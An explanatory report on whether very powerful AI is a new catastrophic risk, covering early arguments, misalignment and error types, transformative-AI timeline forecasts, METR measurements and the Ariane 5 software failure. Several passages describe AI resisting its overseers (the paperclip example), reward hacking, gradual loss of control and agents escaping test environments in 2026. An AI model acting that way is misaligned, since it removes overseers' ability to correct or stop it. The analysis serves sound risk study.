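# Whether Extremely Powerful AI Within Decades Creates a New Class of Catastrophic Risk, and What Small Coding Errors Could Do

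## What the claim says and the terms it uses

Artificial intelligence (AI) appears on many lists of global catastrophic risks, alongside nuclear war, pandemics and asteroid impacts. The argument for including it is roughly that researchers may build AI powerful enough to transform the world within a few decades. Such a system would act on whatever goal its makers gave it, so even a small mistake in the goal, or in the code that installs it, could do far more harm than any bug in ordinary software has done. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) is an early version of the argument from a funder. GiveWell, the charity evaluator from which the grant-maker Open Philanthropy grew, thought it plausible that people would develop systems able to do many or all human cognitive tasks "some time this century". It saw two dangers: deliberate misuse, and an extremely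 powerful system whose values conflict with human interests. It called the argument for the second danger "highly speculative" but still concluded that the stakes justified preparing.

People raised this worry before the technology existed. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for a BBC radio programme, Turing (1951) expected machines to take control at some stage, even if nobody made a mistake, because they would not die and could sharpen their wits by conversing. The mathematician I. J. Good argued in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) that a machine far better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines. It could therefore design a better one, leading to an "intelligence explosion". Good thought human survival depended on building such a machine early, provided that it was docile enough to tell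 people how to keep it under control. Burden and colleagues (2023), in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, treat these early accounts as speculation and date more rigorous work from the 2000s. By then, the main concern was that the people building the machine would make a mistake. In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) described people telling a machine to solve a mathematical problem, which it does by turning the solar system into a calculator, killing the person who asked. He placed this risk fourth in a rough order of probability, just below the possibility that the world is a simulation and gets shut down. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2006) sorted such mistakes into kinds in the draft of a chapter that Oxford University Press published as *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008).

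### Three statements in one

The claim bundles together three statements:

1. Very powerful AI may arrive within decades.
2. A small error in such a system could do far more harm than a small error in ordinary software.
3. The resulting risk belongs with the known global catastrophic risks, and also differs from them.

The first is a forecast. GiveWell relied on surveys in which many AI researchers gave a substantial probability to machines being able to do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person within 10 to 40 years. The second is a claim about engineering. It could be false even if the forecast is right, because the faults of powerful AI might be visible, local and fixable, like other software faults. It could also be true even if nobody builds such a machine for two centuries. The third depends on a comparison with other disasters, since an accident could be enormous by the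 standards of software and still be small compared with the 1918 influenza, which killed an estimated 3 to 6% of the world's population.

The words "may" and "could" make the claim easy to satisfy. Bostrom counted the first atomic bomb test as an existential risk because some people at the time feared it would ignite the atmosphere, although physicists now know it could not have. On his reading, a risk needs only some probability, given what people know at the time. That is a defensible way to decide what deserves study, but a funder deciding how much to spend also needs an estimate of the probability. Yudkowsky conceded that AI offers neither actuarial statistics like those for asteroid strikes nor a well-confirmed model like those physicists use to rule out some disasters. He thought this made AI catastrophes more worrisome. That inference needs an extra step, because ignorance widens the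 range of possible estimates in both directions.

### How large a change, and how large a harm

Transformative AI is AI that brings about a change comparable to, or greater than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. Muehlhauser (2019), in *What Open Philanthropy means by "transformative AI"*, complained that most people who encountered this definition took it to mean something much milder, such as the "4th industrial revolution" that commentators often announce. To show the scale, he charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. They changed much more after the first industrial revolution than around the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars. Open Philanthropy used the term in that sense when it forecast at least a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036.

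The definition specifies an effect but no particular ability, so a system could be transformative without planning anything or outdoing people at every task. GiveWell's own example is an AI that only analyses scientific papers and proposes experiments. It might change the world a good deal, but it would have no skill at strategy, persuasion or hacking. The dangerous error requires a particular sort of powerful AI, so the first statement, even if true, supports the second less than it seems to.

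Global catastrophic risk has no sharp definition. The term usually means a risk of serious harm to human well-being on a global scale, including extinction, though legislators have since written their own definitions. Existential risks are the most severe of these risks. Bostrom defined an existential risk as one where a bad outcome would "either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He arrived at this definition by sorting risks by how many people they affect and how badly. A stolen car is personal and endurable, while genocide is local and "terminal", meaning that the victims cannot recover. The thinning of the ozone layer is global but endurable, and existential risks are both global and terminal. Even a Nazi-style empire that lasted a decade would count as endurable for humanity as a whole, though Bostrom added that this would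 not make it acceptable.

### Objectives, agents and control

An AI system's objective is the quantity that its makers build or train it to increase, such as games won or parcels delivered. Reward is the numerical score that a system receives in training and learns to increase. Designers use reward to convey an objective, but they can seldom measure exactly what they want, so they score something related that they can measure. For example, a company that wants truthful answers may end up rewarding answers that its raters like.

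Misalignment is a difference between what an AI system pursues and what its developers intended. Burden and colleagues define alignment as behaving according to the values of a particular person, an institution or humanity as a whole. A system fully aligned with its developer can therefore still harm everyone else. GiveWell classed this case as misuse and thought it potentially as important as accidents.

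An agent is an AI system that chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal, often with software tools. GiveWell had in mind a narrower kind of agent, which identifies possible actions, uses a model of the world to estimate the outcome of each, scores the outcomes, and picks an action with a high score. In 2015 it was an open question whether advanced AI would take this form, and GiveWell thought that tools without an agent's design might well come first. Developers have since built agents, and in 2026 some agents got out of their test environments.

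Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. It could happen suddenly. Bostrom's best-known example is an AI with the goal of making as many paperclips as possible. In Burden and colleagues' retelling, the AI has a reason to block its overseers, because their interference would mean fewer paperclips, even if nobody designed it to be malicious or to preserve itself. Loss of control could also happen gradually. Jacob Steinhardt, then a doctoral student advising Open Philanthropy, pointed to the Flash Crash of 2010, a stock-market plunge in which automated trading played a part, and suggested that people who delegate more and more to opaque systems may become unable to understand them or step in.

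GiveWell also allowed that an agent with a flawed objective might hack itself and set its own reward to the maximum without harming anyone.

### Two kinds of error

An implementation error is a mistake in the code that makes a program depart from its design. Suppose a firm designs a cleaning robot to earn a point for every gram of dust it picks up, but a programmer connects the score to the wrong sensor. The robot earns points for distance instead, so it learns to drive in circles. A specification error is a mistake in the design itself, so that a program that works as written still pursues something its makers did not want. The robot would have this problem if the code were correct but it learned to tip its bin out on the carpet and collect the same dust again for more points.

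Engineers ask both "Did I build the system right?" and "Did I build the right system?", two questions that GiveWell quotes from a call for research proposals by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit. Most of the classic AI scenarios concern the second question. GiveWell stressed that the feared agent intensely pursues the precise but flawed goal people gave it, rather than misunderstanding them. A small coding error matters to the argument mainly as another way to give the system a wrong goal.

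Yudkowsky's division is similar but draws the line differently. He called trying to build the wrong thing a philosophical failure, and building something that does not work the way its makers think a technical failure. His usual example of a technical failure is a neural network that an army trained to spot camouflaged tanks. It did well on the researchers' photographs but no better than chance on the army's, because all the researchers' tank pictures were taken on cloudy days and the network had learned to recognise the weather. Yudkowsky admitted that the story may be apocryphal. The mistake in it was in the photographs, since the code matched the design and the researchers wanted the right thing. Learned systems produce many faults of this sort, and they count as specification errors only if "design" includes the choice of training data.

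The computer scientist Bill Hibbard and the philosopher Colin Allen both criticized Yudkowsky's account. Yudkowsky had used Hibbard's proposal for machines that learn to value human happiness as an example of technical failure. Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, answered that Yudkowsky had confused reinforcement learning, a general framework for learning from reward, with one particular algorithm. In a commentary printed with *Friendly Artificial Intelligence* (2012), a later version of Yudkowsky's chapter, Allen compared the two warnings to the stockbroker's advice to "buy low, sell high", which is impossible to fault but no practical help. Allen's useful point is that the likely errors depend on how engineers build the AI, and in 2012 nobody could say much about how they would.

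### How people make a model, and where they can go wrong

In ordinary software, a programmer writes the behaviour. If a bank's program charges a fee, an engineer can find the line of code that charges it. Language models, the systems behind today's chatbots and most agents, are trained instead. Engineers write a training program and set up a neural network, which is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. The program feeds the network some text, compares the network's prediction of the next word with the actual next word, and shifts the numbers slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. It repeats this over an enormous body of text.

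This stage is called pre-training. Burden and colleagues describe two ways of adapting the resulting model to a particular task. In fine-tuning, engineers train the network further on examples of the task, which takes far less time than pre-training. In prompting, they leave the network's numbers unchanged and put a description of the task, or a few examples, into the input. Developers commonly add a round of training with reward, in which people or other programs score the model's answers and the training program makes high-scoring answers more likely.

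No one writes the line of code that decides how the model will answer a question about medicine, but people supply everything else, and they can make a mistake in any part of it.

| Where the mistake enters | What people supply | Example of a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Training code | The program that adjusts the network's numbers | A line skips half of the examples |
| Reward | The rule that scores the system's output | Longer answers score higher, whatever their quality |
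| Data | The text, images or records that the system learns from | Every picture of a tank shows a cloudy day |
| Instructions | The request, in ordinary language, at the time of use | An operator asks for "old files" to go and does not say which |
| Test environment | The closed-off computers on which engineers try the system out | Someone leaves a connection to the internet open |

An error in the first three rows may not crash anything. Training may finish and produce a model that works but has an unintended behavior, and correcting the faulty line afterwards does not change that model until the engineers retrain it. Yudkowsky anticipated something like this when he imagined researchers who accumulate working algorithms without a deep understanding of how the whole system operates. He worried about researchers who do not understand their system but feel sure that it will be friendly, though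 he did not think ignorance alone was deadly.

### Three tests for a new class of risk

Whether AI creates a new class of risk depends on what counts as new, and three tests show the relevant differences.

One is severity, meaning how bad the worst case is on Bostrom's scale from local and endurable to global and terminal. A high score would make AI a grave risk but would not by itself make it a new kind of risk, because Bostrom dated man-made existential risk from the middle of the twentieth century and already counted all-out nuclear war as an example.

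A second test is whether the system itself selects the harmful actions. Unlike an asteroid, an agent might change course in response to efforts to stop it, and its makers may be unable to list in advance what it will do. Yudkowsky compared the situation to being driven to the airport by a friend in a strange city, where the passenger can't predict any of the turns but knows where the car will end up. If the destination is wrong, blocking one street does little to keep the car from reaching it. Wars and terrorist attacks also involve somebody choosing the harm, so the risk would be new only if it came from harmful choices that no person made or wanted.

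The last test is whether trial and error can still correct mistakes. People learned to manage fires, epidemics and industrial accidents by going through them repeatedly and adjusting. They can't do this with existential risks, and Bostrom's later *Existential Risk* describes the man-made ones as "threats we have no track record of surviving". For AI, the answer depends largely on how fast its abilities grow and how wide a range of situations it works in. GiveWell observed that engineers can vouch for a bridge because it does a limited job under well-understood loads, whereas a highly capable agent would work in all sorts of circumstances and its abilities might change quickly. But it also noted that chess programs took decades to go from the level of the top few tens of thousands of players to beating everyone, which is slow enough to leave time to find many bugs.

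## The 2016 forecast that transformative AI could arrive by 2036

In May 2016, Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded and then led Open Philanthropy, forecast at least a 10% chance that transformative AI would arrive within 20 years. *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016) presented the estimate as groundwork for making AI risk a major priority that year. The estimate was his own. Open Philanthropy's *Key Writings on AI Development From Our Staff* carries a notice that the organisation has no institutional view on AI and that its staff often disagree. By November 2026, slightly more than half of the 20 years had passed.

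A change "comparable to the industrial revolution" is hard to recognise while it is happening, so Karnofsky added a second definition that people could check more easily. AI would probably count as transformative if it met any one of three conditions:

- It could do everything human scientists do, without help, in developing a technology that then transformed the world.
- It could do the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in 2016, or that earned more than half of all wages, at about the cost of employing people.
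- It took the form of surveillance, weapons or some other AI technology that itself drove such a transformation.

### The case in 2016

Karnofsky looked at surveys first but gave them little weight. The one he found most useful was a 2014 poll of AI researchers by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom. They asked for the year by which there was a 10% chance of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning a system that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median answer was 2024 and the mean was 2034, both within the 20 years his forecast covered. But he suspected that most respondents had answered without much thought. Their dates could also be too early, because people who take part in such polls may be unusually keen on the technology, or too late, because they may have extrapolated from decades when the field was small and poorly funded.

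Karnofsky relied more on an argument about how AI research progresses. One view is that it needs a very large number of specialised insights, with different algorithms for reading the scientific literature, choosing a good research question, and everything else a scientist does. The other view is that a few general methods, slightly adapted, will work almost everywhere. He thought the evidence from neuroscience and AI was compatible with both views, but that recent results gave some support to the second.

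Most of those results came from deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers. This general method advanced several fields at once. In an image-recognition contest, the best team's error rate fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.6% in 2015, compared with 5.1% for a trained human. The error rate for transcribing a standard set of telephone conversations fell from about 24% in 2011 to about 8% in 2015. One system reached human-like scores on many Atari games without game-specific tuning, and in March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, a top professional Go player, in four of five games.

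The decisive step in the forecast was listing the "core open problems", the kinds of reasoning that people could manage and machines could not. Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt, who advised Karnofsky, worked on the list with three others. Karnofsky didn't publish it, but he said that it was not clearly long, that the solutions might overlap, and that no problem clearly required decades of trial and error. He contrasted this with growing meat from stem cells, where researchers can name several steps that are bound to be slow. Taken together, the group's own estimates pointed to at least a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036.

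This part of the argument is also the hardest to check. The three advisers were early in their careers and close friends of Karnofsky, who admitted that they were not a representative sample. Amodei later co-founded Anthropic, one of the companies now building the technology. Karnofsky also acknowledged that a list of known problems leaves out the ones nobody has noticed. He named one possible obstacle, unsupervised learning, which means learning from unlabelled data. Researchers made a great deal of progress on it within a few years, because pre-training a language model requires no labels.

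Critics told Karnofsky that AI researchers had raised false alarms before. He agreed that they had been far too optimistic in at least one period, before the mid-1970s, and that his own organisation would quite possibly have believed them. Since then, he argued, researchers had been fairly cautious, so the history gave only a modest reason to discount their views. Critics also said that such an extreme claim needs extreme evidence. Karnofsky replied that there had been two transitions of this size in the past 10,000 years, one of them in the past 300, so a third would not be unprecedented. These two cases show that such a change can happen, but they are too few to estimate how likely it is in a particular 20 years.

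### What he meant by 10% and 1%

Karnofsky put the probability at 10% or more and was fairly, but not highly, confident that a maximally thorough investigation would agree. He was highly confident that it would put the probability at 1% or more. He called an estimate "robust" if more research was unlikely to change it. A 50% chance of heads for a fair coin is robust, but someone who gives two unfamiliar election candidates a 50% chance each might change that estimate after an hour of reading.

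Both figures are minimums, and he gave no upper limit. To show that he did not assign 10% to every uncertain development, he named two that he gave a 5% or lower chance over the same period: stem-cell meat that competes with ordinary meat, and an extremely effective drug against many cancers. He also described findings that would have lowered his estimate, including a longer and more varied list of open problems, or surveys that predicted much later dates.

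This kind of forecast is hard to refute, because a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036 leaves a 90% chance that it won't have arrived by then. Readers can better assess the forecast by checking whether the conditions Karnofsky relied on have held, and whether people who calculated the odds in other ways got similar answers.

### Cotra's estimate from the brain

Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, made the best-known calculation in a 2020 draft report. She asked when a developer could afford the computing needed to train a single transformative model. Her method, as summarised by the research institute Epoch AI, compares the computing required with the computing that money could buy. Both are measured in FLOPs, and one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on a computer.

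For the first quantity, Cotra used the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* (2022) gives the arithmetic. A brain has about 10¹⁵ synapses, each firing roughly once a second, which suggests about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. Engineered systems tend to be less efficient than evolved ones, so she raised this to 10¹⁶. Training such a network takes far more computing than running it. How much more depends on the "horizon", roughly how long the system must wait to find out whether a change has made it better or worse. The horizon is seconds if the system needs to learn to write better sentences, and may be years if it needs to learn to run a company better.

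Cotra considered three other ways to measure what it took to produce a human mind. She called all of them "anchors" and weighted them by plausibility.

| Anchor | Median training requirement (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| A human lifetime of learning | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Brain-sized network, short horizon | 10³² | 65% for the three networks together |
| Brain-sized network, medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | |
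| Brain-sized network, long horizon | 10³⁷ | |
| Network with as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| All computation by nervous systems during evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

She reserved the last 10% for the possibility that every anchor is much too low. The evolution figure multiplies the 10¹⁶ seconds since the first neurons by 10²⁰ animals alive at any one time and 10⁵ FLOP per second per animal, assuming nearly all of them were about as clever as a nematode worm.

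For the second quantity, she extended three trends. The price of computing would halve about every 2.5 years. Every two to three years, better algorithms would halve the computing needed for a given result. Spending on the largest training run would reach $1 billion in 2025 and then double every two years, up to a limit of 1% of the largest country's GDP.

If the requirement at 2020 efficiency is 10³³ FLOP, meeting it in 2020 would have cost ten quadrillion dollars, since a dollar bought about 10¹⁷ FLOP. By 2040 the price of compute has halved eight times, so a dollar buys 256 times as much. Algorithms have improved at the same pace, cutting the requirement by a factor of 256, to about 4 × 10³⁰ FLOP. Spending has grown to about $180 billion, which buys slightly more than that, so the model becomes affordable in about 2040. Cotra put much of her probability on larger requirements, so her overall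 median was later, at 2052, with a probability of 8% by 2030 and 78% by 2100.

In *Two year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), Cotra recalled her 2020 result as a roughly 15% chance of transformative AI by 2036 and a median of about 2050. *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* lists her figures for 2036 as 2% (conservative), 18% (best guess) and 45% (aggressive).

### The input that threw the result off

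Cotra named the horizon as her largest uncertainty, and it shifts the requirement by several factors of a thousand. In hindsight, the rate of algorithmic progress mattered more. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) compares her inputs with Epoch AI's data for 2020 to 2025. Cotra expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, but they became about 200% more efficient each year. Together with smaller errors in the same direction, this meant that effective computing (computing adjusted for better algorithms) grew by a factor of 10.7 a year instead of the 3.6 she expected. Over five years, the gap compounds to a factor of more than 200.

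Cotra had warned that algorithmic progress was the part she had studied least. Her main source measured how quickly researchers reduced the computation needed to match one 2012 image classifier. That was an easy target by then, and algorithms improved much faster on the hard problems at the frontier. Tom Davidson built a successor to her model at Open Philanthropy in 2023. When the analyst John Crox put the newer data into it, the resulting date for human-level AI was about 2030.

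In a 2022 sensitivity test, Astral Codex Ten changed Cotra's weights, her spending limit, her economic growth rate and both halving times, and the median moved only from 2052 to about 2065. Some of the changes made AI arrive sooner and others later, so they partly cancelled out, which could hide how sensitive the forecast was to each one. Marius Hobbhahn, of the safety organisation Apollo Research, made the more useful objection that Cotra had entered key rates as single numbers. Entering them as ranges would have widened the forecast and given early dates more weight.

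Yudkowsky rejected the approach because he expected some new method to make the calculation irrelevant before the 2050s. According to Astral Codex Ten, no such method had appeared as of early 2026, and existing methods had improved faster than Cotra expected. Yudkowsky was therefore closer on the date, though Cotra better predicted how AI would advance.

By 2022 Cotra had moved her own estimate to 35% by 2036, with a median of about 2040. The first reason she gave was a lower threshold for transformative AI. She had been picturing a system that could do almost everything a remote worker can, but she now thought automating most of the work in AI research would be enough, since the faster research would soon produce the remaining capabilities.

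### Davidson's estimate from base rates

In *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021), Davidson deliberately ignored almost everything known about AI. He asked what someone should believe about when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive if they had gone into isolation in 1956, when the field began, and had since heard only how much effort was going in and that nobody had succeeded yet. He defined AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

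He started from Laplace's rule of succession, a formula for estimating the chance of an event from a record of successes and failures. Each year counts as a trial. Before any trials, the rule gives a 50% chance of success on the first, and each failure lowers the estimate for the next. After 64 failures, from 1957 to 2020, the rule gives a 20% chance of success by the end of 2036.

Davidson thought that 50% was an absurd chance to give the first year of AI research. In his version the user chooses the first-year chance, 1 in *X*. In the simplest case, the chance of success in the next *m* years after *n* years of failure is

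*m* / (*X* + *n* + *m* − 1).

With *X* = 2, this is Laplace's rule, and 16/81 gives the 20%. Davidson's central choice was *X* = 300, which gives 16/379, or about 4%. With *X* = 100 the result is 9%, and with *X* = 1,000 it is about 1%. *X* affects the result more than any other input, and Davidson could set it only by comparing AGI with other ambitious technologies and using his judgement.

Davidson then defined a trial in other ways, as a fixed percentage increase in total research effort or in the computing used for the largest systems. Both were growing fast, so many more trials fit into the years to 2036, and his central estimate rose to 8% using research effort and 15% using computing. After combining the different versions and allowing a 10% initial chance that AGI is impossible, he arrived at 8% by 2036, with plausible inputs giving results from 1% to 18%. He chose 2036 partly so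 that people could compare his figure with Karnofsky's.

Davidson's result counters the argument that decades of failure make success soon very unlikely. The method gives much less than 5% only for someone who would have thought in 1956 that AGI would probably take hundreds or thousands of years. But the method is a poor guide to the present. At the end of 2026, the calendar version gives a 10/379, or 2.6%, chance of AGI in the remaining ten years. The estimate has fallen because six more years have passed without AGI, and the formula doesn't include what AI systems learned to do in those years. Davidson intended the estimate as a starting point for people to revise with other evidence.

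Epoch AI also compared several forecasts, including a 2022 survey of researchers by the group AI Impacts and two sets of estimates from people who regularly make forecasts.

| Forecast | Chance by 2030 | Chance by 2050 | Median year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's brain calculation, 2020 | 8% | 47% | 2052 |
| Davidson's base rates, 2021 | 6% | 11% | After 2100 |
| AI Impacts survey, 2022 | 12% | 40% | 2059 |
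| Metaculus, a public forecasting site | 29% | 63% | 2039 |
| Samotsvety, a group of forecasters | 28% | 60% | 2043 |
| Cotra's personal view, 2022 | 15% | 60% | 2040 |

Most of these forecasts support Karnofsky's 10% estimate or come close to it. They are less independent than they look, because forecasters read one another's work. An earlier survey of 352 experts by Katja Grace and colleagues gave a median date of 2062 and could not have been influenced by Cotra's report, which came later.

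### Ten years on: METR's time horizons

Nothing published by November 2026 meets Karnofsky's second definition. But the broader condition behind his forecast has held up well. Deep learning has not hit an obvious limit, and one family of methods can now be used to write software, solve mathematics problems and answer questions on almost any subject.

The most widely cited measure of the pace comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. A time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the method. METR estimates how long an expert needs for each task, gives the tasks to an AI agent, and fits a curve to the results. In simplified form, the chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t* is

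*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵇ),

where *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h* the chance is one half, so *h* is the 50% horizon. For the 80% horizon, *p* is 0.8, and if *b* is 1 the answer is a quarter of *h*. A model with a ten-hour horizon therefore fails half of the ten-hour tasks and some of the much shorter ones. The figure also has nothing to do with how long the AI itself takes.

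METR originally found that horizons doubled about every seven months. After METR revised its tasks in January 2026, the essay *METR Time Horizons* put recent growth at about tenfold a year, or a doubling roughly every three and a half months, up from about threefold a year before 2024. Part of the difference came from the revision itself. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that the new tasks cut the estimates for two versions of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, by 35% and 57%, and raised the estimate for its successor GPT-5 by 55%. Lower estimates for the older model and a higher one for the newer model make the trend steeper, although the new rate was still within the margin of error of the old one.

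There are other reasons for caution. METR warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable with that task suite. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. This would have exaggerated progress while models were moving through that range. Outside it, difficulty rises fairly regularly with task length, so the effect doesn't explain away the growth since then.

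Another problem is that METR needs tasks it can score. Models are easiest to reward in training when a program can check their answers, as in coding and mathematics, so METR may have been testing them on the kind of work they were learning fastest. On 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported new METR results that included longer and more open-ended tasks. Its full title includes the phrase "getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the exponential trend continued for some abilities, but models did worse where the work needed judgement. METR had models design new tests of AI, but its staff found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

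### How much AI speeds up AI research

The forecasts of very early dates depend on AI doing AI research. If each generation of models helps build the next one sooner, progress could accelerate in a way that Cotra's trend lines and Davidson's trials don't account for. In the extreme case, called recursive self-improvement, AI systems improve AI with little or no human help, much as Good imagined.

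From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff had unusual access to Anthropic, where they examined internal data on training, computing and unreleased models, and interviewed employees. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports the main findings. As of October, Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at about twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic's own index of test scores showed a 1.9-fold increase in pace, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in computing was not the cause. It attributed about 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI, but called that share very uncertain.

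In informal polls, Anthropic's employees reported far larger effects, estimating that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and an individual can speed up without the whole company speeding up. A programmer who writes code in a tenth of the time may still have to wait a week for a training run. Staff also told METR that research advanced mainly with AI assistance and that fully autonomous contributions still played a smaller part.

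METR itself pointed out weaknesses in the twofold figure. The index covers tasks that are easy to verify, and progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later pace look fast. Anthropic also had the right to remove non-public information, and it cut most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgement. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, and a finding that its models were improving twice as fast could please investors as well as alarm others.

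Readers reacted very differently. Cotra, who now works at METR but was speaking only for herself, thought that Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its safety policy. The blogger Zvi wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that a naive extrapolation leaves less than a year before full recursive self-improvement. He placed the result several months ahead of *AI 2027*, a scenario from the AI Futures Project, which expects very rapid progress. He also noted that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

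Data from other companies point towards slower progress. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), Ramez Naam used internal figures from OpenAI and Google on the work AI completes there. The tasks were messier than METR's, and AI could complete only much shorter ones. The length of task that AI could complete at OpenAI with an 80% success rate grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's chart would suggest. Naam had little data from Anthropic, which has published less, so he could not test METR's finding directly.

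Both findings can be true. AI may be improving twice as fast on problems with checkable answers while people who use it for ordinary research see much smaller gains. The early dates are realistic if, over the next few years, progress on checkable problems carries over well to ordinary research. If choosing a research direction or judging a result stays difficult for AI, people will still limit the pace of research, however fast AI writes the code.

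### Whether progress will slow

Sources also disagree about how long the current pace can last. *METR Time Horizons* links the faster growth to training with reward and predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. While this training uses a small share of a developer's computing power, the developer can multiply it several times over without much extra cost. Once the share is large, the training can grow only as fast as the developer's total computing power. Even so, the essay gives a median of about three years to AGI. METR saw no evidence at Anthropic that algorithms, computing power or data would seriously delay progress over the following 12 months, but said it had no confidence in that conclusion, having changed its mind several times during the investigation.

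Early in 2026, Astral Codex Ten put the mainstream range of forecasts at the late 2020s to the 2040s. Later dates came mainly from people who expect current methods to stop short of transformative AI. Those who think language models lack an essential ingredient have no reason to extrapolate METR's trend, because in their view it measures progress towards something other than transformative AI.

Most of these calculations also leave out the possibility that someone deliberately delays development. Epoch AI notes that Cotra's model ignores outside events that could hold up development. Government restrictions on advanced chips or large training runs would be one such event. Her dates are best read as estimates of when developers could build the system if nobody stopped them.

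### What counts as arrival

The forecasts disagree partly because the forecasters used different definitions. Müller and Bostrom asked about AI that could do most professions as well as a typical person. Davidson required AI that could do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human. Grace and colleagues asked about AI that outperforms humans at all tasks. A system could fall short of all three and still meet Karnofsky's definition if it could take over the work of scientists in one sufficiently important field. A person could therefore give 2035 under Karnofsky's definition and 2060 under Grace's without contradiction. Cotra's own median moved about ten years earlier partly because she changed her threshold.

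Narrower definitions don't remove the problem. AI Impacts asked experts when AI would reach each of 32 milestones, such as providing telephone banking services as well as a human. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*, which checks their forecasts, calls it "hard and subjective" to decide when AI first reached each one. The telephone banking milestone could mean answering most callers correctly, or handling the angry and confused ones too.

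The forecasts also refer to different moments. Cotra estimated when a developer could afford to train a transformative model. Karnofsky's first two conditions concern what AI can do, whereas his original definition requires the transition itself. These moments may be years apart. A developer may use a new model internally for months before releasing it, and companies then have to find out where it is reliable, reorganise work around it and satisfy regulators. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect adoption to be slow.

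AI could therefore meet Karnofsky's condition about jobs in 2035 while most people were still doing those jobs. A forecaster who said "by 2036" would then be right about what AI could do, but not about how much the economy had changed. The delay between capability and adoption might be much shorter in AI research, because developers are the first users of their own models and need nobody else's permission to adopt them. For the risk of a dangerous error, the date the capability arrives matters more than the date of wide adoption, since a faulty system can do harm as soon as somebody runs it.

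## Small errors in ordinary software, from Ariane 5 to the CrowdStrike update

The harm that small errors do in ordinary software is a baseline for judging whether a small error in powerful AI could do far more. Investigators have described three well-known cases in enough detail to follow each mistake from the code to the damage.

### Ariane 5, 1996

The European rocket Ariane 5 first flew on 4 June 1996 and started to break up after about 39 seconds. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traced the loss to a line of code that converted a number from one format to another.

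The guidance software stored a value related to the rocket's horizontal velocity as a 64-bit floating-point number, which can hold very large values. It then converted this to a 16-bit signed integer, which can hold only whole numbers from −32,768 to 32,767. Engineers had written the software for an earlier rocket, Ariane 4. Ariane 5 followed a different path and gained horizontal speed much faster, so about 37 seconds into the flight the value was too large and the conversion failed.

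Programmers can protect a conversion by adding instructions for what to do when a number doesn't fit. The engineers had identified seven variables that could cause this error, but they protected only four because they wanted to limit the computer's workload to 80%. They believed the other three were physically limited or had a large margin of safety. The Board found no evidence that anyone had checked this against trajectory data.

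The calculation wasn't needed. It belonged to a routine that aligned the guidance system before lift-off. On Ariane 4, the routine kept running for a while after the countdown ended, so that the crew could restart an interrupted countdown without spending 45 minutes or more on a new alignment. They had used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 didn't need it, but the engineers kept it, presumably because they were reluctant to change software that worked.

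The failed conversion was in a useless calculation, and the rocket could have survived it. But the specification required the guidance computer to shut down after any error, on the assumption that errors come from random hardware faults and that a backup could take over. The backup ran the same software and had failed for the same reason one 72-millisecond cycle earlier. The active unit then sent diagnostic data, which the main computer processed as flight data. The main computer swung the engine nozzles to their limit, the rocket met the air at an angle of more than 20 degrees, and the boosters tore loose, which triggered the self-destruct system as designed.

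The rocket broke up about two seconds after the guidance failure, too soon for anyone to step in. The accident destroyed the rocket and its four research satellites and scattered debris over about 12 square kilometres, mostly mangrove swamp and savanna. Investigators recovered both guidance units, read their memories and reproduced the failure in simulation. The Board reported on 19 July, just over six weeks after the flight.

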